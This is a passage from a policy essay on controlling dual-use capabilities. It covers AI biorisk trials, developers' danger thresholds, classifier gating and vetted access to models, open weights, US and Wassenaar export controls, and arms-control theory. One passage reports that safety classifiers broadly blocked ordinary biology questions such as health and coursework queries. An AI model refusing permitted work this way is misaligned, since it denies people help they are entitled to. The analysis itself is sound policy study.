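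Nobody has published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst that the best models could do. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder, and it split the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified. The results may therefore understate the risk from newer models, but they can't show that a novice who did well in the trial could complete a real project.

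Work at a computer gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and design problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also did better than experts on three of the four question sets that both attempted, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

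The models often did better alone than when novices used them. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives average scores on a virology troubleshooting test of 22 per cent for experts, 28 per cent for novices using models, and 55 to 61 per cent for the latest models alone. So the novices got much less from the models than they could have, and may get more with practice.

### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

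Developers already decide when their models need extra protection, without waiting for laboratory trials. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, defined by the kind of person the model could help.

| Threshold | What a model above it could do | Anthropic's judgement in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1, known weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Anthropic treats Mythos 5 and Opus 5 as above it, and judges that Mythos 5.1 is above it |
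| CB-2, new weapons | Replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon | Anthropic places all three below it, with growing doubt |

These thresholds compare what a person can do with the model to what the same person can do without it, a difference that can't be measured directly the way kilograms of plutonium or floating-point operations can. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, its most capable model when it came out in June, says it is hard to tell with full confidence whether the model passes CB-1. The company therefore treats it as having passed and applies the protections. It did the same for Opus 5 in July. In September it was firmer about Mythos 5.1, judging that the model "has CB-1 capabilities".

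Anthropic did most of the testing itself. But the consulting firm Deloitte supplied biodefence specialists to probe Mythos 5, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics helped design tests of biological prediction, and outside experts graded several exercises. These experts compared the model favourably with a knowledgeable specialist, especially at combining findings from different fields. They also found that it made arithmetic mistakes, showed little originality, and tended to present invented quantities as confidently as sourced ones.

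The strongest sign that Mythos 5 might be near the CB-2 threshold came from an exercise in protecting rice. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs scored higher than every specialist pair on both science and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that each plan would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

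Six pairs are a very small sample, the estimate of 40 to 95 days is a guess about work that nobody did, and no one carried out the plans. But the exercise shows why the danger can't be separated from the benefit. A model that lets a general microbiologist do the work of a rice specialist could be very useful to farmers in a year of crop failure, and the same ability would let a weapons team do without a specialist it couldn't recruit.

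These tests raise concern about a different user from the novice in the laboratory trial. In the chemical exercises, the model gave more help to people who had more expertise and asked better questions, though non-experts also benefited. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 could "materially increase" a well-resourced expert team's chances of success, and calls the resulting risk low but higher than for any previous model. Bostrom's apocalyptic residual includes few such teams. David Manheim, who founded a research group on catastrophic risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and the article notes that those who do rarely have the skill. The worry is that AI could give more of them the skill.

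A developer's judgement of its own model is open to doubt because the developer has a commercial reason to play down dangers that would delay a release, and some critics think it also has a reason to exaggerate them. An anonymous biologist in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* accuses Anthropic of making strong public claims about biological risk on weak public evidence, and fears that the claims will lead to harsh rules for biology in general. Independent trials could settle some of these doubts, but they take months, and Hong and colleagues published their results after newer models had replaced the ones they tested.

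On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI made this classification itself, although Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model before release. Such help can't be sorted into safe and dangerous kinds, because a bank's security team needs to find the same flaws as a thief. OpenAI therefore limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers and sold a version that refuses advanced requests.

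### One model under two sets of rules

Anthropic has done something similar on a larger scale. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 is for the public and has classifiers, programs that check conversations for sensitive topics, mainly in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. If a classifier in Anthropic's apps flags a request, an older and weaker model answers it, and the user gets a notice. Companies that build their own software on Fable 5 can have the request blocked instead.

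Mythos 5 lacks the relevant restrictions, and Anthropic offered it first to vetted organisations that defend important software. The company was also preparing a programme for vetted biologists with specific beneficial projects. In September, it again gave only vetted people and organisations direct access to its new Mythos model, Mythos 5.1, and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as before. Google DeepMind is also looking to give trusted users access to its leading models through the British lab.

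The principle resembles the general purpose criterion in the chemical weapons treaty, because permission depends partly on who wants help and why. A company can apply it much faster than a treaty body can, and can change its classifiers overnight. But a biologist it turns down has no court to appeal to, and another company may decide differently. The table lists the main measures developers use, what each forbids, and what someone has to observe.

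| Measure | What the developer withholds | What someone has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Answers to certain requests, from everyone | Every request |
| Switching to a weaker model | The best model's help with sensitive topics | The topic of every conversation |
| Vetted access | The full abilities, except from approved users | Each applicant's identity and purpose |
| Removing hazardous material from the training data | Some specialist knowledge, from everyone | The training data, before training |

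Removing hazardous data is the only one of these that requires no checks on users. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, and Britain's AI Security Institute filtered biological-threat material from the training data of several small language models. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests, and they were much more resistant than models with ordinary safety training to later attempts to teach them this material. But they could still use such information if it was given to them, for instance in a document. Filtering may also be less suitable for a model meant to help vaccine researchers, who need some of the same knowledge.

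Refusals and weaker answers affect many more people than the dangerous few. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions sent users to the older model. The anonymous biologist complains that Fable 5 blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. Anthropic acknowledges that it put its classifiers' coverage ahead of their precision to launch sooner, and promised to improve them. DNA screening has the same false-alarm problem, but far more people ask a chatbot about biology than order genes.

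Refusals cover only a few topics, but the classifiers have to examine every conversation, including those about poetry. thezvi notes that users of Fable must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Many customers already accept this monitoring from a company they can leave. If a global enforcer required it of every developer, nobody could avoid it by switching to another.

A government can also restrict a model far less selectively than its developer does. According to the anonymous biologist, the US government issued an export-control directive in June 2026 that suspended access to Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic took the model down. Because of concern about some of the model's abilities, everyone lost the others too, including help with contracts and homework, until access resumed.

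### Models that anyone can download

All these arrangements depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it privately and train it further. After that, nobody can vet the users, read their requests or withdraw a dangerous ability.

In 2026 RAND tested several open-weight models for biological risk. Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that their capabilities were "quite comparable to those of frontier models". She says that developers can't enforce safety controls after release, and that many capable actors could get a capable model without its safeguards. She also calls these models a central part of the AI ecosystem, because they support open research and let organisations use AI without depending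 on another company. Such organisations include hospitals that aren't allowed to send patients' records to outside firms.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted users on 9 June. If the same lag held for biology, an open model of similar ability would be available to everyone in about October. It may arrive later, because Epoch's estimate comes from general tests and an open model could be weaker in virology, especially if its developer filtered the training data. The lag could also grow if closed developers kept more of their best methods secret, or shrink if an intruder stole a closed model. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted biological abilities.

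A four-month delay leaves little time to prepare other defences. The Senate's bill on DNA synthesis would give the Commerce Secretary a year just to write the rules. But a company could at least use the delay to warn governments about a new ability.

An enforcer that wanted more time could forbid developers to publish the weights of models above a danger threshold. The ban would have to be enforced against only the few companies that train such models, but every university and hospital that relies on the published weights would lose access to them. The ban would also need wide international agreement, because Chinese companies publish several of the strongest open models.

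Small models made for biology raise the same problem outside the large companies. *Silicon meets DNA* describes how researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Arc's openly published Evo models to write whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked and killed *E. coli*. Doctors may one day use such viruses against infections that resist antibiotics. Compute thresholds tend to miss models this small, and a large developer's access programme is unlikely to cover the next such model.

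### Controlling capabilities, users and actions

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues that controls should target particular capabilities, users and actions rather than whole fields of science. Its author, Ross King of Cambridge University, led the work on the robot scientist Adam and has spent his career trying to automate science. This gives him reason to prefer controls that let the field continue, but he also warns that AI scientists could connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions.

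King distinguishes between software that assists a person, software that plans and carries out research on a computer, and systems that run physical experiments. An enforcer could use these distinctions to treat two programs differently even if they contain the same language model. It could leave alone a program that summarises papers on influenza, but require records and human approval for one that can run experiments by instructing laboratory robots. This wouldn't stop someone from following the first program's advice in a laboratory themselves, as the novices in the trial did.

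In most places, the law targets how AI is used. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions where nobody develops the most advanced models. It found that prohibitions address what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm". Waiting is acceptable for fraud, because courts can punish the fraudster and compensate the victim, but it is not acceptable for a pandemic. Only 22 per cent of the provisions in the study were in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

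Controls on actions can work earlier if they apply to preparations. RAND (2026) proposes nine measures against biological attacks that use AI, including restricted access to sensitive models, stricter screening of customers and materials, and faster responses to outbreaks. RAND expects that cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual, while a well-funded group is more likely to respond to higher costs or the risk of being caught. It also wants developers to monitor how people use their models and share warning signs with other companies and governments, because signs that look harmless separately may together indicate a plot.

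Sharing records across companies and countries would give an enforcer a much better chance of noticing a dangerous project before it finished, without forbidding anything new. It would also link records of what people asked an AI to records of what they bought. If someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, there is no record of what they asked, so the warning would have to come from a DNA supplier or a laboratory that hadn't seen the conversation.

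## Two attempts to list general technologies for export control

Officials have tried at least twice to put general capabilities on export control lists. Export controls restrict what people may send abroad but not what they make or use at home. A global enforcer would have a harder task, since it would have to restrict use everywhere.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the Commerce Control List, which covers goods, software and technical knowledge that exporters may need a licence to send abroad. Many entries come from agreements among allies in the Australia Group or in the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods.

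By 2018 many members of Congress thought this system was too slow for new technology, especially technology going to China. Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, passed that year, required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and to control their export. At a minimum, exporters would need a licence to send them to countries under an American embargo, including an arms embargo. Congress did not define "emerging" or "foundational".

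### Fourteen categories and two undefined words

The bureau began in November 2018 with a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, titled *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018). The notice listed fourteen categories, including biotechnology, robotics, 3D printing, data analytics and quantum computing. The artificial intelligence category alone had eleven examples, from neural networks to machine translation. Controls worded that broadly would have covered a large part of modern engineering.

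The bureau did not propose such a control. It called the categories "representative" and asked the public how to find specific technologies within them that were essential to national security. It also said it did not want to extend its powers to "fundamental research", which broadly means science that researchers intend to publish. So the final list differs from these categories partly because the bureau set out to find specific technologies within them.

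Universities and companies still had reason to worry, because American rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, even in an American laboratory. A broad control on genetic engineering could therefore have required licences for some foreign doctoral students, unless their work counted as fundamental research.

In August 2020 the bureau turned to foundational technologies in *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies* (2020). This notice gave examples instead of categories: equipment for making semiconductors, lasers, sensors and underwater systems. Many such items were ordinary enough to need no licence for most destinations. The bureau also asked whether to include "any enabling technologies, including tooling, testing, and certification equipment". Including them would have extended the controls to items a step further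 removed from any weapon, such as instruments for testing chip-making machines. The bureau also asked whether to control particular users and uses instead of the technology itself.

University associations submitted comments that November (APLU, *Comments on Commerce BIS Foundational Technologies ANPRM*, 2020). The Semiconductor Industry Association (2020), which represents American chip companies, began its comments by calling continued American leadership in semiconductors essential to the country's economic and technological leadership. Chip companies commonly object that when only one country restricts sales, foreign rivals take the customers and the revenue that would have funded research. The argument is self-interested, but Congress had accepted part of it when it required officials, in the Act, to consider how controls would affect American development and whether they would stop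 the technology from spreading.

Several commenters asked the bureau to set specific parameters for "foundational". In a proposed rule from May 2022, *Commerce Control List* (2022), the bureau gave up distinguishing foundational from emerging technologies. It explained that a technology can be both at once, because one company may already use it while others are still developing it.

The rule was itself an example, as it concerned four natural poisons from marine and other aquatic organisms: brevetoxin, gonyautoxin, nodularin and palytoxin. The toxins were not new, but there were new and better ways to synthesise and purify them. The bureau said that sorting technologies into the two classes had sometimes delayed controls, and that the Act did not require it. From then on it would call them all "Section 1758 technologies". The scope of the controls stayed the same, but officials no longer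 had to decide what kind of technology something was before judging whether it was dangerous.

### What the bureau listed

The bureau had made 47 controls under section 1758, according to *Emerging Technology and Foreign Technology Analysis*, a set of slides apparently from early 2025 by bureau officials Tara Gonzalez and Kate Koren. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement or the Australia Group had agreed to 46 of them, and the other had expired.

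The Act may have changed less than the notices suggested, because both groups were already adding new items to their lists. When the bureau published its first five controls of this kind in May 2019, including one on discrete microwave transistors, it was mostly choosing from a longer Wassenaar package. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Imposes Controls on Five Types of ‘Emerging Technologies’* explains that the bureau first published the items it considered recently developed and left the rest for later. The bureau could also influence the groups, as the marine toxins show. It first proposed to control the toxins on its own, but by January 2023, when it issued *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023), the control was part of a package carrying out the Australia Group's decisions.

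The table compares some of the 2018 categories with items the bureau later listed.

| Category in the 2018 notice | Item later listed | Examples of what that item leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology | Four marine toxins (2023); automated peptide synthesisers above a set scale (2024) | Most genetic engineering |
| Artificial intelligence | Software specially designed to automate the analysis of geospatial images (2020, since expired) | Speech recognition, translation and most other neural networks |
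| Microprocessor technology | Software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, used in the most advanced chips (2022) | Software that can design only older kinds of chip |
| 3D printing | Equipment for making metal parts (2024) | Ordinary plastic printers |
| Quantum information | Quantum computers above set levels of size and accuracy, with related parts and software (2024) | Small or error-prone machines |

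The items in the last two rows come from a September 2024 rule, summarised in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies*. They seem to fall outside the 47 because the Wassenaar members had not agreed as a group to control them, though several allies had similar controls.

Peptide synthesisers are the best evidence for careful drafting. These machines join amino acids into short chains called peptides, which include several dozen medicines and some toxins. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) first asked for comments, it acknowledged "many legitimate uses" but said that better machines made it easier to produce toxins that were already controlled. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) then proposed to control "certain instruments for the automated synthesis of peptides". The final rule, of December 2024, covers machines that are at least partly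 automated and can work at a scale of 1 millimole or more, which is roughly two grams for a peptide of twenty amino acids.

That limit exempts machines that make only the smaller amounts many research laboratories need, and a customs officer can check it against the manufacturer's specifications. But a user could reach the same total by running a smaller machine repeatedly, so the limit distinguishes types of equipment better than users' intentions. It also works only because the amount a machine can make affects the potential harm, much as it does for uranium.

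The attempt to list part of artificial intelligence went less well. In January 2020 the bureau listed software for analysing geospatial images, such as satellite photographs, and required a licence to send it anywhere except Canada, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Comments Requested on New Export Licensing Rule Affecting Imagery Analysis Software*. The rule covered only software that trained a neural network for this job and had several other features, including a graphical interface for marking objects such as vehicles or houses. It did not cover software that trained a similar network through typed commands.

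This was a temporary classification, which the bureau could extend to a total of at most three years. It renewed the control in January 2022, as Justia's *Bureau of Industry and Security January 6, 2022* (2022) records. This is almost certainly the control that Gonzalez and Koren list as expired in January 2023. The bureau could name a product, but the useful ability came from general methods that it couldn't list without controlling ordinary machine learning. It later controlled AI mainly through chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the bureau formally removed its unenforced control on the weights of advanced models.

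The bureau's aims also limit what we can conclude from its choices. Gonzalez and Koren say that a key to effective controls is setting them above what foreign suppliers can already provide. In 2015 the bureau lifted the national security control on a type of etching machine for chips after officials visited a Chinese company that made it and a factory that used it. In 2023 it added controls on newer etching machines, including atomically precise equipment available only from Wassenaar members. Like the diffusion rule's exemption for published model weights, this approach suits a government that wants to keep a lead, so many items missing from the American list might still belong on an enforcer's list.

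Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026) reported in June that another rule under Section 1758 had gone to the White House for review. The description was too vague to predict what the rule would cover.

In October 2026 the Treasury proposed a much broader list for another purpose. The proposal would bar Americans from certain transactions with foreign persons engaged in "prohibited technology". According to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act*, the term would include DNA sequencing technology, certain bioinformatics software, laboratory automation and cloud laboratories. The list can include such broad enabling capabilities because the rule would restrict only a few kinds of transaction. An American hospital could go on using its sequencer. If a regulator used the same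 wording to restrict the use of sequencers, it would stop the hospital too.

### Software that breaks into computers

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement made the other attempt in December 2013. Journalists and human rights researchers had found European companies selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. Two of the best-known products were FinFisher, from a British and German group, and the spyware made by the Italian company Hacking Team. The members wanted to control such sales without controlling software in general.

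Their definition of "intrusion software" had two parts. A program first had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. It also had to do one of two things:

1. take data from the device, or change data on it;
2. change the normal path by which a program runs, so that it carries out instructions supplied from outside.

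The members controlled the systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology (technical knowledge) for developing it. They left out intrusion software itself, partly because a traveller with an infected phone would otherwise be exporting a controlled item.

Security researchers objected mainly to the second test and to the control on technology. To show that a flaw is serious, a researcher often writes an *exploit*, a short program that uses the flaw to make a computer run outside instructions. Modern devices have protections against this, so a convincing exploit usually has to defeat them, and it then meets both parts of the definition. A written explanation of how the exploit works, or an email sending that explanation to a software company in another country, could count as technology for developing intrusion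 software.

The exemption for public information made this worse. Wassenaar controls don't apply to technology in the public domain, so a researcher could publish a flaw where criminals could read it without needing a licence, but might need one to report it privately to the foreign company that could fix it. Security firms had a similar problem with their tools for penetration testing, in which a client pays them to attack its network and report the weak points.

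European Union countries put the 2013 wording into force at the end of 2014. In May 2015 the American bureau proposed a stricter version that required licences for every destination except Canada and, by default, refused them for items that used *zero-day* exploits, which rely on flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The bureau received about 260 comments, nearly all critical. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. That autumn Hewlett-Packard cited legal complications when it withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, which was held so that manufacturers could learn about flaws and fix them.

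The bureau never put its 2015 proposal into force. In 2016 the American government asked the other members to renegotiate, and in December 2017 they agreed on narrower wording.

| Subject | Wording of 2013 | Wording of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Related systems and software | Specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software | Specially designed to generate, command and control, or deliver it |
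| Technical knowledge | Technology for developing intrusion software | The same, except for vulnerability disclosure and responding to cyber incidents |
| Software updates | No special exemption | Exempt if the tool only provides updates, the device's owner or administrator authorises them, and the result is not itself intrusion software |

"Command and control" is narrower than "operate" or "communicate with", because it describes directing intrusion software on other people's devices. "Vulnerability disclosure" covers reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, so that they can fix it. The definition of intrusion software itself remained. The United States adopted the text in a rule of October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. The rule also added a broad exemption from licensing, which does not cover exports to certain governments or to buyers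 who the exporter knows will attack systems without permission.

The narrower text still applies to the companies that prompted the control, but even the original version depended on governments to use it. Italy gave Hacking Team a general export licence and withdrew it only in 2016, the year after leaked emails exposed the company's customers. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling spying software to Turkey without a licence. Many governments can still easily buy commercial spyware, because an exporting state that approves of a sale can license it.

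The drafters could distinguish code by who received it and why it was sent, but not by its content, because the exploit in a bug report may be identical to the one in a spying product. This brings the text close to the general purpose criterion in the chemical weapons treaty. That criterion is easier to apply here than in a chemical plant, because a sale or report has a named recipient, and a company that sells spyware to police forces has brochures, contracts and support staff that can show what the product is for.

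### Careful drafting or a failure to list?

Both readings of the narrowing are partly right. Careful drafters were able to define a control when the harmful version of a technology had an observable feature, such as a machine's output or the recipient of a bug report. If step 4 of the argument against the narrow enforcer means that lists are useless for general technologies, this counts against it. But some of the narrowing came from lobbying and from the need for dozens of governments to agree, which doesn't show that a broader list was technically impossible.

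But neither list covered the general ability. The bureau controlled four toxins but not synthetic biology, and Wassenaar members controlled the tools of the spyware trade but exempted much of the knowledge it depends on. This may be good enough for export control, because slowing a rival or embarrassing a spyware company is useful even when others evade the controls. But an enforcer trying to prevent catastrophes would need to know that what was left off the list could not cause one.

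The difficulty is clearest in the phrase "specially designed," which keeps general-purpose products such as text editors outside the control even if attackers use them to write exploits. By 2026, general AI models could find unknown software flaws and write working attacks, and OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to their strongest models because of these abilities. Such a model would probably fall outside the intrusion-software control if its developer had trained it for general use. Removing the phrase would extend the control to these models, but also to text editors.

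## How far an enforcer would have to reach

A text editor that an attacker uses to write exploits looks the same as one that a novelist uses, and nearly every computer has one. Similarity and prevalence are separate obstacles to control, and in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe try to measure both for every kind of modern weapon. Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, but states have still agreed to limit many of them, from warships to long-range rockets. Vaynman and Volpe try to explain why some limits are harder to agree on than others.

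*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military use of a technology from civilian use. It is high when the military and civilian versions look different, come from different development programmes and appear in different places, and when converting one into the other takes a long time. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It tends to be high when the technology has many uses and each extra unit is cheap.

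Low distinguishability makes cheating hard to detect, so inspectors need to see more. High integration means that inspections expose more of a country's other secrets. Inspectors looking for armed drones at a factory, for example, would also learn how the country makes its other military drones, and perhaps pick up trade secrets about commercial ones. Rating a technology high or low on each measure gives four zones.

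| Zone | Easy to tell military from civilian use? | Widely used? | What Vaynman and Volpe expect | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Yes | No | Agreements, with few obstacles | 2 |
| Detection constraint | No | No | Agreements with intrusive inspections, or bans on a narrow set of activities | 6 |
| Disclosure constraint | Yes | Yes | Agreements that rely on each side's own spying, or on restricted inspections | 16 |
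| Dead zone | No | Yes | Almost no agreements | 5 |

The data cover 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed character over time, so there are 29 episodes.

Space technology shows how a change of zone can matter. In the 1960s, American officials thought their own intelligence would reveal a strategic weapon in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 contains no inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies and shipping companies were coming to depend on satellites. The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet side wanted the Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could disclose enough to "create an unacceptable risk". Bad relations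 don't fully explain the failures, because the same governments signed a treaty on long-range missiles in 1979.

Military and civilian rockets, by contrast, became easier to tell apart. In 1964, talks on a missile freeze failed partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so the United States stopped asking for inspections and the two sides agreed on limits. An enforcer could try to create this kind of difference deliberately. Denatured reactor fuel was an early attempt, and slow cables between AI chips would be another.

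The technologies in the dead zone were cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 and biological weapons since 1953. Only biological weapons led to an agreement, and it has no means of verification.

Vaynman and Volpe scored the 29 episodes themselves and judged that 23 strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. When the theory predicts no agreement, it is easy to confirm if nobody wanted one. For example, they count motor vehicles as strong support, although they record no attempt to negotiate about them.

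### The technologies the study leaves out

Vaynman and Volpe's data cover only weapons and the platforms that carry them. This leaves out most enabling capabilities, including components, technologies that improve other weapons, support systems such as communications, and means of production. In the online appendix to *Dual Use Deception*, they quickly scored twelve such technologies and rated ten as widely used, with military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. The ten include semiconductors, high-performance computers, 3D printing and electricity.

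Adding technologies such as electricity would have made the theory look stronger, because the dead zone would fill up with technologies that no treaty limits. Vaynman and Volpe decided that this would be misleading, since states may lack such treaties simply because they would gain little from them. Two rival countries can both benefit from more electricity, so neither has much reason to ask the other to stop generating it.

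They add that nobody has seriously considered an international limit on these technologies. That claim is too strong if export controls count as limits, as they do elsewhere in the study, because the Wassenaar members restrict exports of some transistors and some chip-design software. But each member remains free to build as much as it likes at home.

So the study doesn't show that a treaty on enabling capabilities must fail, because it has no real attempts to examine. If governments came to believe that a capability could kill a billion people, the gain from restraint would no longer be small, and the difficulties of detection and disclosure would matter a great deal.

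Vaynman and Volpe predict that any sign of military use of artificial intelligence would be hidden in the software, and that a government would refuse to reveal its software because the rest of its armed forces and industry use the same methods. They suggest managing what states do with AI instead of what they possess. They admit that this allows a response only after the damage, which they think may be tolerable, but it would not be for a pandemic. They also discuss only the inspection of finished systems and don't consider counting the chips that train them, which needs much less access to the software.

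The theory is about states that can refuse inspection, whereas an enforcer might be able to insist on it. A rough precedent is Germany after the First World War, where the Allies could inspect about 7,000 factories without consent. Many of the factories could make both civilian and military goods. The inspectors had orders to separate general machinery from machinery meant for weapons, but even inside the factories they often couldn't tell the two apart, and one firm made artillery under cover of railway work. The inspectors left much of the machinery in place and had to keep returning unannounced.

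An enforcer might also worry governments less than a rival's inspectors would, though its staff would still come from particular countries. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use international nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. They eventually accepted inspections, and Vaynman and Volpe think this was easier because a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. An AI data centre or a drug company's laboratory would reveal much more, unless the monitoring were filterable in Daley's sense and reported only whether the site complied.

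### Two weapons with the same scores

Chemical weapons and modern biological weapons have identical scores in the study. Both are hard to distinguish from civilian work, isolated within the armed forces and closely tied to civilian industry. Yet the study places chemical weapons in the detection zone, where a treaty with inspections is possible, and biological weapons in the dead zone.

Vaynman and Volpe explain this by whether military or commercial secrecy mattered more in each negotiation. Military secrecy mattered more in the chemical case. The chemical industry objected to inspections, but governments already regulated it heavily at home, and by the 1990s its technology was mature enough that inspectors would learn little of value to a competitor. Commercial secrecy mattered more in the biological case, because biotechnology companies were competing over new discoveries and strongly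 opposed inspections.

This fits the failure of the inspection protocol in 2001 fairly well, but it doesn't explain why the Biological Weapons Convention itself lacked inspections. Governments negotiated the treaty between 1968 and 1971 and signed it in 1972. The recombinant DNA technique that made genetic engineering commercially interesting arrived in 1973, so there was hardly a biotechnology industry to protect. Vaynman and Volpe's own history gives better reasons. The Soviet Union would not have accepted inspections, and the United States thought germs had so little military value that nobody would gain much by cheating.

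The dates are also a problem. Vaynman and Volpe start the period of high integration in 1953, with the discovery of DNA's structure, although they say that genetic engineering was what mattered for civilian use. If the period started with genetic engineering in 1973, the treaty would fall in the earlier period, in the detection zone. Under the theory, a treaty there should have either inspections or a narrow ban, but this one has a very broad ban and no inspections. The treaty fits the theory badly in either period, and Vaynman and Volpe score it as only moderate support.

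The judgment about which kind of secrecy mattered more also comes from the same negotiations the theory is meant to explain. The theory therefore can't be used to predict whether a treaty is possible for a technology with mixed scores. Still, the contrast suggests that wide civilian use is a greater obstacle while an industry is young and full of secrets, as AI and DNA printing are now, than after it has become routine. Two cases can't establish this, and an enforcer might not be able to wait for an industry to age.

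### Seven cases side by side

The table compares the seven cases by how much an enforcer would have to forbid and monitor, which would matter more to it than whether rivals can agree. The rules are those in force in October 2026, unless the entry mentions a proposal.

| Case | Bottleneck | What is forbidden | What someone must monitor | Rough number of sites or users | What could remove the bottleneck |
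|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Weapons, for treaty members that don't already have them | Nuclear material and the plants that handle it | More than 1,400 sites | Small, cheap enrichment, perhaps with lasers |
| Chemical weapons | No scarce ingredient, but armies need tonnes | Toxic chemicals held for a hostile purpose | Listed chemicals and plants that could make weapons | More than 4,000 ordinary plants, plus sites with listed chemicals | Small attacks already avoid it |
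| Biological weapons | None that inspectors can rely on, though lack of skill stops some groups | Germs and toxins held without a peaceful purpose | Laboratories, fermenters and suppliers; no international body does this | Unknown, but much of biology and the drug industry | AI advice and robots that replace skill |
| DNA synthesis | A few makers of DNA, machines and reagents, where germs aren't available elsewhere | Supplying dangerous DNA without a good reason, mostly under voluntary rules | Every order and every job on a printer | Few sellers, but nearly every molecular biology laboratory as a customer | Printers that need no special supplies |
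| Automated laboratories | A few providers, for customers without laboratory skills | Little beyond existing rules on listed germs and exports | Customers and whole experiments | About 15 organisations at most | Capable robots on ordinary benches |
| AI training | Large numbers of specialised chips | Nothing by size; MIRI's draft would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and some research | Chip clusters and training runs | Just over 30 models above the EU threshold by mid-2025; under MIRI's draft, every cluster larger than 16 H100s | Better algorithms, cheaper chips, published weights |
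| AI help with research | The developer's control of the weights | Some answers, for users the developer hasn't vetted | Every conversation | A few developers, but probably hundreds of millions of users | Published weights, about four months behind |

Step 5 of the argument against the narrow enforcer claims that because the danger lies in general capacities, the enforcer must restrict the capacities themselves. The column of prohibitions gives this claim little support, since chemical companies still own reactors, biologists still order DNA and the public still uses language models. The exception is MIRI's draft, which would stop a whole line of AI research, but no government has adopted it.

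The monitoring columns support the weaker claim that an enforcer has fewer parties to monitor when the harm depends on something scarce or when a few companies sell access to the capacity. In those cases, monitoring covers between about 15 organisations and a few thousand sites. When the enforcer has to look at how people use a capacity, it covers nearly every user. The number can also change greatly for the same technology, as it would if DNA printers replaced mail-order DNA.

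The table probably makes an enforcer's job look easier than it would be, because nobody wrote these rules to make a catastrophe nearly impossible. International chemical inspectors would probably never find a secret laboratory that made a few litres of nerve agent, but that gap may be tolerable when the worst result is a local attack. A few hundred chips slipping through would not have defeated the main aim of the diffusion rule, which the United States has since abandoned. An enforcer trying to prevent even a single release of a pathogen couldn't tolerate gaps of that size, so it would need to watch more than present authorities do, and it might also forbid more.

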